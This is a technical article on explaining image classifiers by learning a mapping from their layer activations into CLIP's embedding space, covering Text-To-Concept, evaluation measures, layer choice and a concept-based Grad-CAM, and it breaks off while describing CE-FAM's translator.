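# Explaining a classifier's output by mapping its internal layers onto a separate concept detector

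## What the method explains, and what it needs

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, together with a probability. Most classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations. The numbers they multiply by, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. A classifier trained on bird photographs may return only "Northern Flicker", the name of a North American woodpecker. It computes that answer through millions of multiplications and additions, none of which is labelled "red stripe" or "dotted belly".

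One family of explanation methods takes such labels from a second network, the concept detector, which already recognises properties that people can name. Researchers learn a mapping that converts the classifier's internal numbers into the kind the concept detector uses, then read off which named properties the classifier's numbers encode. The approach has no settled name. It has been published under terms such as text-to-concept alignment, translator functions and aligners, but the versions share most of their plan.

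### Layers, activation maps and concepts

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, called its activations. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, a layer consists of many small filters. Each filter passes over the whole image and gives a high number wherever the pattern it was trained to detect appears. The numbers from one filter, arranged by position in the image, form an activation map, which is one channel of the layer.

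Activation maps are much coarser than the photograph. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, has 2,048 channels in its last convolutional layer. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each channel is a grid of only 7 by 7 positions. An explanation based on these maps can locate a bird's head but hardly the rim of its eye. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and have no convolutional filters in their later layers, but researchers can arrange the activations by patch position and use them as activation maps.

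Averaging each activation map over all its positions leaves one number per channel. For ResNet-50, this produces a vector of 2,048 numbers, called the embedding, that represents the whole photograph. The classifier's final layer uses the embedding to compute a score for each species and converts the scores into probabilities. Averaging discards position, so the embedding can encode that the picture contains something red, but where the red appears can be recovered only from the activation maps.

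In the usual account, a classifier's later layers detect more complex patterns than its earlier ones. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes an animal classifier whose first layers detect colours and simple textures, whose middle layers detect body parts and fur, and whose last layer detects whole animals. Nobody programs in the intermediate patterns. They emerge because they help to separate the classes, and several classes can share them, as cats and dogs share paws. Räz, a philosopher, accepts that there is evidence for this account but thinks the methods behind it are unreliable, for a reason related to what a concept is.

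In this field, a concept is any property that people can name and recognise. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) lists colours, textures, parts of objects and whole objects. Räz distinguishes a concept's extension, which is everything that falls under it, from its meaning, which includes what follows from it, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Labelled pictures supply only extensions, so saying that a bird classifier has the concept "red stripe" means only that some pattern in its activations appears when a picture contains a red stripe. The pattern may also respond to other things. In Räz's example, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane, and both descriptions fit the same pixels. Some activations may not correspond to any human concept.

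### What a saliency map leaves open

The most familiar way to explain an image classifier's output is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the photograph in which strong colours mark the pixels that mattered most. Grad-CAM, a standard method of this kind, adds up the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighting each map by its effect on the predicted class's score.

A saliency map shows where in an image the evidence for a prediction lies. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) includes one for the prediction "Northern Flicker" that highlights the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. A viewer still cannot tell whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both influenced the prediction, or how much the head counted relative to the feathers. The paper's bird heatmaps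 nearly always highlight the head or upper body, so they differ little between species.

People fill this gap with guesses, which can be wrong. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) examines a network that classifies birds by comparing patches of a new photograph with stored example patches. The test alters one property of a photograph (hue, saturation, shape, texture or contrast) and compares the network's similarity scores for the original and altered versions. If the score falls after a change of hue, hue mattered. For one pair of patches, a human viewer would have looked for something green, but changing the hue made little difference because the network had matched the patches on texture, contrast and shape. A heatmap would have marked the same patch whether the network had matched on hue or on those other properties.

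Saliency maps can also influence what people look for. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a user study in which participants who saw the maps mentioned legs, outline, tail and belly more often when explaining a classification, while those who didn't see them mentioned colour and background more often. A heatmap shows shape and position on the body but can't single out colour, so viewers may come to neglect colour even where the classifier depends on it.

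Achtibat and colleagues measured how much the missing information affects people's judgements. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to exploit a thick black border around the images, and asked participants to judge from an explanation whether the border had influenced the prediction. With Grad-CAM maps, participants recognised the influence in 74.9% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 52.6% of the others. With Integrated Gradients, which scores single pixels, they scored 53.7% and 49.7%, about chance level, yet reported the highest confidence of any group. With Achtibat and colleagues' own method, which splits the heatmap by channel and adds example pictures of what each channel responds to, participants scored 89.1% and 72.6%, but they rated it the least clear of all. Participants also knew beforehand which flaw to look for, whereas a person inspecting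 an unfamiliar classifier would not.

Even these richer explanations contain no words. The researchers looked at the example pictures and named the channels themselves, calling one "red spot" and another "black eyes", a process they describe as subjective. A concept detector replaces this manual naming.

### Which concept, where, and how much

A full explanation of the Northern Flicker prediction has to show which concept the classifier's activations carry, where in the photograph that concept lies, and how much it affected the output. Kuroki and Yamasaki argue that few methods do all three, and their survey of earlier work supports this. Some methods name a concept and estimate its effect but cannot locate it in the image, while others locate a pattern but leave the viewer to name it.

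Birds make good examples because ornithologists already have names for their parts. *Where is the Model Looking At?* (2020) uses attributes such as "Throat Color: Yellow", which has the greatest influence on the prediction "Common Yellowthroat". When the network predicts the shape of the bill, the heatmap for that attribute covers the head, and when it predicts the colour of the underparts, the heatmap covers the belly. The technique fails on an attribute without a clear location, such as an aircraft's "aspect ratio", for which the heatmap highlights the tail.

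The answer to the third question can be a negative number. Kuroki and Yamasaki examined a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue songbird, that ResNet-50 had labelled a goldfinch. Among the concepts they tested, "yellow" had a large negative effect on the score for indigo bunting. When they covered the yellow regions patch by patch, the classifier changed its answer to indigo bunting. The explanation is useful because it points to an error and its likely cause. But this is a single photograph, and covering a patch removes its texture and outline as well as its colour, so the result is stronger evidence that those regions caused the error than that their yellow colour did.

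The questions need separate answers because a concept can be clearly present in an image without affecting the classifier's output. If the woodpecker sits on a branch, a concept detector will find "branch" in the photograph and a heatmap will locate it correctly, but the classifier may predict the same species with the branch removed.

### How CLIP compares an image with a text

A concept detector can be a network trained on labelled attributes, such as bill shapes that annotators marked in thousands of bird photographs. Many recent versions instead use a vision-language model, most often CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), because such a model accepts any concept a user can write down.

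CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, and a text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two jointly on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. Each training batch of N pairs gives N × N possible combinations of a picture with a text, of which N are real. Training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion false combinations.

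The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products; the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. A value near 1 means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction. After training, a photograph of a woodpecker lies closer to the phrase "a photo of a woodpecker" than to "a photo of a teapot", and this holds even for phrases that nobody chose in advance as labels. To classify a picture, CLIP computes its cosine with every phrase on a list and converts the results into probabilities. These probabilities depend on which phrases are on the list, and one phrase will always rank first even if none fits the picture.

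The wording of the text given to CLIP also affects its accuracy. Radford and colleagues found that a bare class name can be ambiguous. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, contains both. Putting the name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%, and averaging the embeddings of 80 such sentences added another 3.5%. The original CLIP was weak at counting objects, judging the distance to the nearest car and recognising tumours in tissue samples. Kuroki and Yamasaki report that the most prominent features of a picture tend to dominate CLIP's response, which makes finer concepts hard to predict. An explanation that takes its concepts from CLIP inherits these weaknesses. The last is serious for a bird classifier, because two species may differ in a ring around the eye.

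A user cannot compare the bird classifier's embedding with a phrase in the same way. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers and a common version of CLIP produces 512, so the cosine between them is undefined. Vectors of equal length would still not be comparable, because separate training runs give their entries unrelated meanings. The method therefore needs a mapping from the classifier's embedding space to CLIP's.

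### From activations to a tested explanation

The method starts with a trained classifier and a trained concept detector and freezes the weights of both. Researchers pass a large set of images through the two networks and train the mapping to predict the concept detector's embedding of each image from the classifier's activations. For a new photograph, they apply the mapping and compare the result with the embedding of a phrase such as "red stripe"; the similarity is the concept score. They then trace the score back through the mapping to the classifier's activation maps to produce a heatmap of the concept region. Finally, they alter the activations that carry the concept, run the rest of the classifier, and measure the concept contribution as the drop in the probability of "Northern Flicker".

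The mapping can be very simple. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) use a single linear layer, which only multiplies, adds and shifts. To check it, they ranked ImageNet's classes by how well the mapped embeddings of their images matched the phrase "in a tree". The animals at the top of the list often appear in trees, although the network under study had never received any text.

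These steps require access to the inside of the classifier, because the mapping uses its activations and the last step changes them. A service that returns only labels and probabilities is not enough. If the detector is CLIP, the images for training the mapping need no concept labels, because CLIP's own embeddings serve as the targets. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, needed only a fifth of the ImageNet training set. The method also requires a list of concepts to look for. Yamauchi and colleagues used language models to propose 130 descriptions for each image and its predicted class, while Kuroki and Yamasaki warn that too long a list adds noise from irrelevant concepts. Omitting the right concept does more harm, because the best match on the list can then be mistaken for an explanation.

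The mapping is a side branch. It maps a copy of the classifier's activations into the concept detector's space, while the original activations continue through the remaining layers to the label as usual. Nothing from the branch feeds back into the classifier, so, as Yamauchi and colleagues point out, the added parts cannot lower its accuracy. One can also add them to a classifier already in use, whereas a concept bottleneck model makes its prediction through the concepts and needs a network built or retrained for the purpose.

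A concept score alone is no evidence that the classifier used the concept. Yamauchi and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that a classifier had correctly labelled "cat". The method of Moayeri and colleagues, applied to the whole image, returned "cushions" as the explanation. The picture did contain cushions, and the classifier's activations carried enough information for the mapping to find them, but that does not mean the classifier answered "cat" because of them. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, record the same objection to probes (small models that predict a concept from a layer's activations), which may pick up a mere correlation that the network never uses.

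*Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2022) uses a distinction from the theory of causation between association ("What if I see?") and intervention ("What if I do?"). A concept score shows an association, in this case that these activations tend to occur with red stripes. To learn whether the red stripe led to "Northern Flicker", someone has to change the activations that represent it, run the rest of the classifier again, and check whether its output changes. The mapping helps to choose which activations to change.

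## Learning the mapping between the two models

The idea of joining two separately trained networks with a small learned layer is older than its use for explanation. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi cut convolutional networks in two and trained linear layers to connect the bottom of one to the top of another. This technique is known as model stitching, and Moayeri and colleagues call the resulting hybrids "franken-CNNs". If a hybrid still classifies images well, the two networks must encode much the same information, in forms that a linear layer can convert from one to the other. Later studies used stitching to compare how well networks represent images, typically joining networks of the same architecture. Moayeri and colleagues describe their own method, Text-To-Concept, as related to stitching, but they joined networks of very different designs to connect a classifier's embeddings with phrases.

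### Fitting the mapping

Moayeri and colleagues trained the mapping on the ImageNet training set, about 1.28 million photographs. They passed each photograph x through both networks to get two embeddings, f_s(x) from the source network (the classifier) and f_t(x) from the target network (CLIP). When the classifier is ResNet-50, f_s(x) has 2,048 numbers and f_t(x) has 512.

The mapping predicts f_t(x) from f_s(x). It has the form Wᵀf_s(x) + b, where W is a table of weights with one row for each of the classifier's numbers and one column for each of CLIP's, and b is a list of 512 constants. Training finds the W and b that make the average squared error over the training images D as small as possible:

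W, b = argmin (1/|D|) Σ ‖Wᵀf_s(x) + b − f_t(x)‖²

Each column of W affects the prediction of only one of CLIP's 512 numbers, so learning the mapping amounts to 512 separate linear regressions on the same 2,048 inputs. Together, W and b hold about 1.05 million values, compared with roughly 25 million weights in ResNet-50.

Moayeri and colleagues learned the mapping by gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections, and about six passes through the images were enough. They first had to rescale the embeddings so that every network's embeddings had the same amount of variation, because some networks' embeddings vary so little that limited numerical precision spoils the fit.

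A random fifth of the ImageNet training images gave roughly the same result as the full set, though that is still more than a hundred images for each unknown in a single regression. When the researchers instead kept all the images of some classes and none of the others, about a third of the classes were enough. The mapping evidently generalized to kinds of object absent from its training data. The researchers ran both tests on mappings from three networks onto another image network, so the figures may differ somewhat for CLIP.

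This training doesn't use phrases. CLIP's text encoder embeds them afterwards, but CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate cones of the shared space. Without a correction, part of every cosine similarity between an image and a phrase reflects this gap, regardless of what the image contains. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) fit the same kind of mapping for two older convolutional classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19, and correct for the gap by mean-centring the image embeddings and the phrase embeddings before comparing them.

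### Affine and nonlinear mappings

A mapping of the form Wᵀz + b is called affine. It can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points but cannot bend it. Moayeri and colleagues used only affine mappings because a more flexible one might significantly change the meaning of its input.

Suppose that a bird classifier's embedding encodes bill shape and belly pattern but not the red stripe on a Northern Flicker's head. A large nonlinear network could learn that birds with this bill and belly have a red stripe, and produce a vector close to the vector for the phrase "red stripe". The user would then wrongly conclude that the classifier had encoded the stripe, when the mapping had inferred it. An affine mapping can also exploit such correlations, but only by adding up weighted features, which limits how much it can infer.

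Researchers have argued for years over how complex a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks (2026)* notes that a probe's accuracy reflects the probe's own capacity as well as the information in the layer, and that some researchers recommend linear probes to address this while others recommend more complex ones. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) used both kinds: two linear classifiers, a set of decision trees, a neural network with a ten-unit hidden layer, and a variant of that network that searches several layers for the units it needs.

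A mapping can also combine linear and nonlinear parts. *GCAV* (He, 2025) aligns concept embeddings from different layers of a network in one shared space. It passes each embedding through a small nonlinear network, which evens out differences between layers, and in parallel through a linear layer, which preserves the original concept information. The sum of the two outputs is the aligned embedding. Kuroki and Yamasaki's CE-FAM also uses a multi-layer translator rather than a single linear layer.

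Even linear probes can give different results depending on how they are fitted. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn? (2026)* examines a network for telling individual animals apart and compares three linear probes for concepts such as the animal's sex. It measures their performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept receives a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both adjust their weights to separate the two groups of images, gave nearly the same result at every layer. A simpler probe used the direction from one group's average activations to the other's. Its AUROC for sex never exceeded 0.77, although sex could be read linearly along a different direction.

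The training objective also affects how well the mapping works. Moayeri and colleagues tried training the same affine mapping on ImageNet's class labels. This version trained the mapped embedding to be more similar to the text embedding of the correct class name than to those of the other 999, regardless of how close it was to CLIP's embedding of the image. They compared the two objectives on two ResNet-50s and two vision transformers. On tasks resembling ImageNet, the label-trained mapping was about 5% more accurate on average. On unrelated tasks, such as recognising textures, colours, shapes or hair colour, it was about 11% less accurate, because the label objective doesn't penalise the loss of information that doesn't help to separate the training classes. Concept explanations need information about textures and colours, so the original objective, which also requires no labels, is the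 better choice here.

The same researchers also suggest computing the mapping from the classifier's final layer, though they did not test this. They would solve for a mapping that, followed by CLIP's embeddings of the class names, reproduces that layer's output exactly. This would need no images and might preserve the classifier's behaviour more faithfully.

### Measuring the fit

The mapping has to work on images that played no part in its training, so Moayeri and colleagues tested it on ImageNet's test set, with two measures. R-squared, written R², is the usual measure of a regression. For one of the target's numbers,

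R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value for an image, ŷ the value that the mapping predicts and ȳ the average over all test images. A mapping that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The other measure, retained accuracy, tests whether mapped embeddings are still good enough to classify with. The researchers feed them into the target network's classification layer and divide the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the network reaches with its own embeddings. If the network classifies 80% of the images correctly with its own embeddings and 72% with the mapped ones, retained accuracy is 90%.

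They applied both measures to pairs drawn from 27 networks. These included convolutional networks and vision transformers, some trained with labels and others self-supervised (trained on unlabelled images). Three had adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately disturbed images, and eight were CLIP models. All except the CLIP models were trained only on ImageNet. R² exceeded 0.6 in many pairs and was higher between networks with similar architectures or training. Many of the networks mapped well onto CLIP, although CLIP was trained on different images and on text.

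Vision transformers trained with labels did better still. Their mapped embeddings often gave higher accuracy than the target network's own, so retained accuracy rose above 100%. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the richer information in the transformers' embeddings. The result also shows that retained accuracy is a limited measure of how closely the mapping reproduces the target's embeddings. A mapped embedding counts as correct if it falls on the right side of the class boundaries, and a strong source network can achieve that without a close match.

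R² has a different limitation, which is that it averages over all the variation. A value of 0.6 means that 40% of the variation is unpredicted, but it doesn't show which 40%. The ring around a bird's eye accounts for little of the variation among photographs of dogs, trucks and teapots, so the mapping could lose it entirely with hardly any change in either figure. A high R² also doesn't show that the classifier relies on the information that the mapping recovers.

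Moayeri and colleagues investigated why a linear mapping works between networks trained so differently by examining the principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. They reduced each network's embeddings to the 40 leading components, ranked by variation, and fitted the mapping again. Among CLIP models, and among ResNets trained by the same general approach, each component of the target depended mainly on the component of similar rank in the source. The embeddings of these networks therefore captured much the same main differences between images, in much the same order. The pattern did not hold among vision transformers trained with labels, even though these networks retained the most accuracy, so matching components cannot be the whole explanation.

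### Why a longer target vector is harder to predict

Mapping onto CLIP works better than mapping from CLIP. Retained accuracy was not high when CLIP was the source and an ImageNet network was the target. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's shorter vectors, which give the regression fewer numbers to predict from.

If the source embedding has 512 numbers and the target has 2,048, the mapped vectors can vary in at most 512 independent directions, whatever the values in W. If the target embeddings vary in more directions than that, the mapping cannot predict the rest. In the opposite direction, the regression has four source numbers for each number it must predict.

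Two other results support the same conclusion. Moayeri and colleagues tried leaving the classifier's embedding unchanged and mapping the phrase from CLIP into the classifier's space, but this was less effective. On tasks resembling ImageNet, they also found that regression lowered accuracy relative to training on labels by only 1.5% for the ResNets, but by 8.5% for the vision transformers. They suspect this is because the transformers' embeddings are shorter than CLIP's, which makes it too hard to predict CLIP's full embedding from them but still allows them to be used to separate the classes.

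Embedding length is probably not the only factor. The same study notes that networks' embeddings are highly redundant, with most of their variation in far fewer directions than they have numbers. A 2,048-number embedding may therefore be easier to predict than its length suggests. CLIP may also map poorly onto other networks partly because it was trained on different data. Either way, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 numbers suits a CLIP model with 512 better than a small vision transformer does.

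### What the mapped embeddings recognise

A concept score is only useful if it is high for images that contain the concept and low for others. Moayeri and colleagues first tested this with zero-shot classification. They compared each mapped embedding with the embeddings of phrases for a list of categories, as CLIP does, without labelled examples. On a task with 17 broad categories, self-supervised vision transformers, which had been trained without class labels, reached 85% accuracy. In a few cases, mapped embeddings classified images more accurately than the CLIP model whose text encoder had embedded the phrases.

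Most networks were only slightly better than chance at reading digits, and CLIP also did poorly. The researchers suggest that features distinguishing a 3 from an 8 are of little use to a network trained on ImageNet. Most networks outperformed CLIP on colours, but this is weak evidence because the test set had only eleven plain patches, one for each colour. Each patch therefore accounts for about nine percentage points of the score.

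The test closest to an actual explanation used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes that annotators had marked for the presence or absence of 28 attributes. The researchers mapped ResNet-50's embeddings to CLIP's space and scored each attribute by the cosine similarity between the mapped embedding and CLIP's embedding of the attribute's phrase. AUROC was 0.8 overall and at least 0.75 for 72% of the attributes. It was highest for parts of objects, some of which scored nearly perfectly, and lowest for colours.

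A plain patch contains only one colour, whereas a photograph of a truck contains the colours of the truck, the road and the sky. The weakness matters a good deal for bird species, which often differ in the colour of a crown or throat. RIVAL10 is also a favourable test in one respect, since its photographs come from the same source as those used to train the classifier and the mapping.

Moayeri and colleagues then trained a linear layer to predict the ten classes from the 28 concept scores, which makes a simple concept bottleneck model. It reached 93.8%, while a linear classifier that received the annotators' attribute labels reached 94.5%. The gap is surprisingly small given that the attribute predictions are often wrong, probably because the scores contain more information than the attribute labels. For example, the cosine with "wheels" may be higher for a typical truck than for a typical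 car, and the linear layer can use that difference. The model's mistakes could be explained in terms of the concepts. In one case it labelled a photograph of a truck "ship", and the concept that favoured "ship" most strongly over "truck" was the colour blue, presumably because of the sky in the picture.

Concept scores can also describe a whole collection of images. Moayeri and colleagues compared ImageNet with ObjectNet, a set of photographs that were taken in people's homes and that ImageNet classifiers handle poorly. Using a ResNet-50, they found significantly higher scores for "indoors" on ObjectNet. Someone monitoring a classifier in use could watch for such shifts, even when scores for individual images are unreliable.

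### Choosing a concept detector

Instead of predicting CLIP's embeddings, a mapping could predict the output of an attribute recogniser trained on labels, or it could pass its result to a language model that writes a description. One could also train a probe for each concept directly on the classifier's activations, without a second network.

| Approach | Cost | Vocabulary | Main source of error |
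|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute recogniser | People label every attribute in many images, once for all classifiers | Only the labelled attributes | Mistakes and disagreements in the labels |
| Vision-language model | No concept labels | Any phrase a user can write | Poor match between phrase and image for unusual or fine concepts |
| Language model reached through CLIP | No concept labels, but text generation for each vector | Free text, without a prepared list | CLIP's errors, and words that fit only loosely |
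| Probe trained on labels | Labels for every concept and a new probe for every classifier | One concept per probe | Features that merely accompany the concept in the training images |

Kumar (2026), in *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations*, calls concept-annotated image collections costly and subjective. CUB, the best-known collection for birds, covers 200 species and attributes such as "belly colour: yellow". Its attribute labels are noisy enough that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled part of the data for each of the eleven attributes they studied. An attribute recogniser trained on the original labels would learn their mistakes, and a mapping onto that recogniser would pass them on.

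CLIP avoids the labelling but may match a phrase to different images than people would. In *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis (2026)*, twenty participants explored a collection of images and recorded the concepts they found in it. For the median participant, CLIP's similarity scores correlated moderately with the person's own assignments of images for only 20.3% of the concepts (range 4.7% to 61.5%). CLIP did better on the 24 most popular concepts, with a moderate correlation for 15 of them. About 60% of the other concepts were personal, each used by only one participant. Ornithological terms are standard among experts but rare elsewhere, so neither figure predicts how well CLIP would handle a bird guide's vocabulary.

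The wording of a concept also causes problems. In image searches, Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation and weights the parts of a long phrase unevenly. They got better results by splitting a query such as "a dog on the beach at sunset" into three phrases and requiring a high score for each. The concepts used in an explanation should likewise be short phrases without negation.

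With a language model, nobody has to guess the right phrases in advance. Moayeri and colleagues demonstrated this on the classifier's final layer, which stores one vector of weights for each class. Each vector is as long as the embedding, so the same mapping converts it to CLIP's space. They then used ZeroCap, an existing captioning program in which a CLIP embedding guides the language model GPT-2, to complete the phrase "Image of a" with a single word. Crowd workers who saw each caption with a collage of images from its class judged 95.1% of the captions relevant for ResNet-50, 94.5% for a Swin transformer and 92.2% for a self-supervised vision transformer.

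The result is good evidence that the mapping works on vectors that don't come from any single image. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because relevance is an easy standard to meet. "Bird" is a relevant caption for any woodpecker or finch, but it cannot explain why a classifier labeled an image as one rather than the other.

Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, train a decoder to turn a layer's activations back into an image. They compare this image with one reconstructed by an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and restore images. The layer has discarded any details that appear in the autoencoder's image but not in the decoder's. In their user study, non-experts could identify various relevant and irrelevant concepts this way. The method doesn't need a predefined list of concepts, but viewers have to name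 the concepts they see.

A probe is the most direct alternative. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier and the concept "yellow belly". One collects photographs with and without a visible yellow belly, records the classifier's activations for each, and trains a small model to tell the two groups apart. Its accuracy on new photographs indicates how much information about the concept the layer contains. Labeling is most of the work, and every further concept needs more labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability (2025)* adds that such probes can find only concepts that someone was already looking for and had defined well enough to label. A list of CLIP phrases has the same limitation, though extending it takes far less work.

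The two approaches are closer than they seem. If t is CLIP's embedding of "yellow belly", its product with the mapped embedding is

t · (Wᵀz + b) = (Wt) · z + t · b

where z is the classifier's embedding. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the classifier's own numbers plus a constant, and this is exactly what a linear probe computes. Apart from the scaling in the cosine, then, an affine mapping turns every phrase into a linear probe, with weights Wt that come from CLIP instead of labelled examples. Once the mapping exists, a thousand concepts cost hardly more than one.

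Labelled probes are easier to check than mapped concept scores. If a probe fails on labelled test photographs, either the layer lacks the concept in a form the probe can detect or the probe had poor training data. If a mapped concept score fails, the fault may also lie in the mapping or in how CLIP represents the phrase. Labelled probes are weakest when the training set is small. *Probing the Probes (2025)* trains probes on 10 to 1,000 examples and generates the pictures that each probe responds to most strongly. With more examples, probes trained as classifiers came to respond to a dog's eyes and snout, and the probe for "car" showed fewer accidental associations. A second type of probe hardly changed with the amount of data, so more labels do not help every method.

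### Choosing a layer

Text-To-Concept maps the classifier's embedding, the last stage before the label. This is convenient because each image gives a single vector, but the embedding may not be the layer where a concept is easiest to detect. In *Concept Probing (2025)*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite choose a layer separately for each concept, because a probe's performance depends heavily on the activations it receives. Their method selects the layer automatically, based on how informative its activations are about the concept and how regular they are with respect to it. They report that tests on a variety of networks and datasets support the choices. The method is for probes trained on labels, so applying it to a CLIP mapping would require labelled images for at least some concepts.

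Some evidence supports always using the last layer. Alain and Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer of deep convolutional networks and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. But they were predicting the network's own classes, which the last layer is trained to separate, and a colour or texture may be easiest to detect in an earlier layer. *Layer by layer, module by module* reports that intermediate layers of vision transformers often give better probes than the last one, mainly because the images in the later task differ from those the network was trained on. A bird classifier given ordinary bird photographs should suffer less from this problem than one given drawings or X-rays.

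High accuracy at a layer also does not necessarily mean that the concept arose there. In many networks each layer adds its result to a running total, so information that entered early remains readable for many layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge? (2026)* addresses this in language models by picking the layer where the average probe score for examples with the concept rises most steeply, provided that accuracy there is close to its peak. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* instead focuses on layer 9, because pushing the activations along the concept's direction there best balanced a strong effect against damage to performance.

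The mapping may work better if it uses several layers instead of one. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations (2026)* describes a procedure that starts with the layer from which a linear regression best predicts the labels, also favoring activations that spread evenly in all directions. It then adds layers one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. The procedure is designed for accurate prediction, but the same idea could be used to choose layers for an explanation.

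The advantage of using the last layer to explain a label is that everything the classifier uses must pass through it, but the information may have changed form by then. An early layer can detect a red stripe, and later layers can merge it with the bill and the belly into a single pattern that stands for "Northern Flicker". A mapping from the last layer's embedding might then find the species but not the stripe, even though the classifier would have given a different answer without the stripe.

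## Locating a concept in the input

A concept score describes a whole photograph. If a woodpecker photograph scores high for "red stripe", the user doesn't know whether the score came from the bird's head or from a red berry behind it. The embedding contains no positions, so Kuroki and Yamasaki use an adapted form of Grad-CAM to trace the score back to the activation maps.

### From a class score to a concept score

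*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell et al., 2016) explains a class score by how much it would change if the activations changed. Let y be the classifier's score for one class, before it becomes a probability, and let A_k(i, j) be the activation of channel k at row i and column j. The gradient ∂y/∂A_k(i, j) is the rate at which y changes as that activation alone increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives all of these gradients in a single backward pass.

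Grad-CAM averages the gradients of each channel over all positions, which gives one weight per channel, and then adds up the activation maps with those weights:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

heatmap = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the heatmap keeps only the positions that raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet by drawing a box around the largest bright region, and the error rate rose from about 60% to 75% when they left ReLU out. They attribute the negative values to other classes in the picture.

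Nothing in the formula requires y to be a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that any differentiable output will do, and they also made heatmaps for image captions and for answers to questions about a picture. A concept score is differentiable too, so Kuroki and Yamasaki put the score S_t for a phrase t in place of y:

β_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S_t/∂A_k(i, j)

concept region = ReLU(Σ_k β_k A_k)

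The gradient runs from the concept score back through the mapping to the activation maps, without passing through the classifier's final layer. Two classifiers that differ only in their final layers would therefore highlight the same region for "red stripe", even if only one of them used the stripe to tell species apart.

### A worked example

For example, a network might have two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. Channel 1 is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, and channel 2 is 4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, so each channel averages 1. If the score for "red stripe" is 0.9 times the average of channel 1 plus 0.1 times the average of channel 2, the score is 1.0. With an affine mapping, 0.9 and 0.1 are the weights Wt, which the mapping and the phrase together determine.

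Raising any one cell of channel 1 by 1 raises that channel's average by 0.25 and the concept score by 0.225. The gradient is the same in all four cells, so β is 0.225 for channel 1 and, by the same steps, 0.025 for channel 2. Multiplying the activation maps by these weights and adding them gives the heatmap:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.225 × 4 = 0.9 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0.025 × 4 = 0.1 |

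The entries add up to 1.0, which is the concept score. When the mapping is affine and the score is a dot product, the heatmap entries before ReLU always add up to the score, apart from the constant that the mapping adds. In this case, we can get the same numbers without gradients by applying the weights 0.9 and 0.1 to the two activations at each position and dividing by four.

A user rarely sees those numbers, because programs usually rescale a heatmap so that its brightest point is 1 and then lay it over the photograph. Entries of 0.009 and 0.001 would produce the same picture as 0.9 and 0.1. A concept that is absent from the photograph can therefore get a bright, convincing region, so the user should check the concept score before looking at the map. Selvaraju and colleagues tried a safeguard for class scores in one of their tests, rejecting a class if the highest value in its map fell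 below a threshold.

### CE-FAM's translator and its choice of layer

Kuroki and Yamasaki suspected that the last layer of a classifier no longer holds enough information about simple features such as colours. Their method, CE-FAM, therefore takes activations from four stages of ResNet-50. It averages each activation map to a single number, which gives vectors of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers for the four stages, and joins these into one vector of 3,840. A mapping they call the translator then reduces this vector to 2,048 numbers, then to 1,024, and finally to 512, the length of CLIP's embedding.

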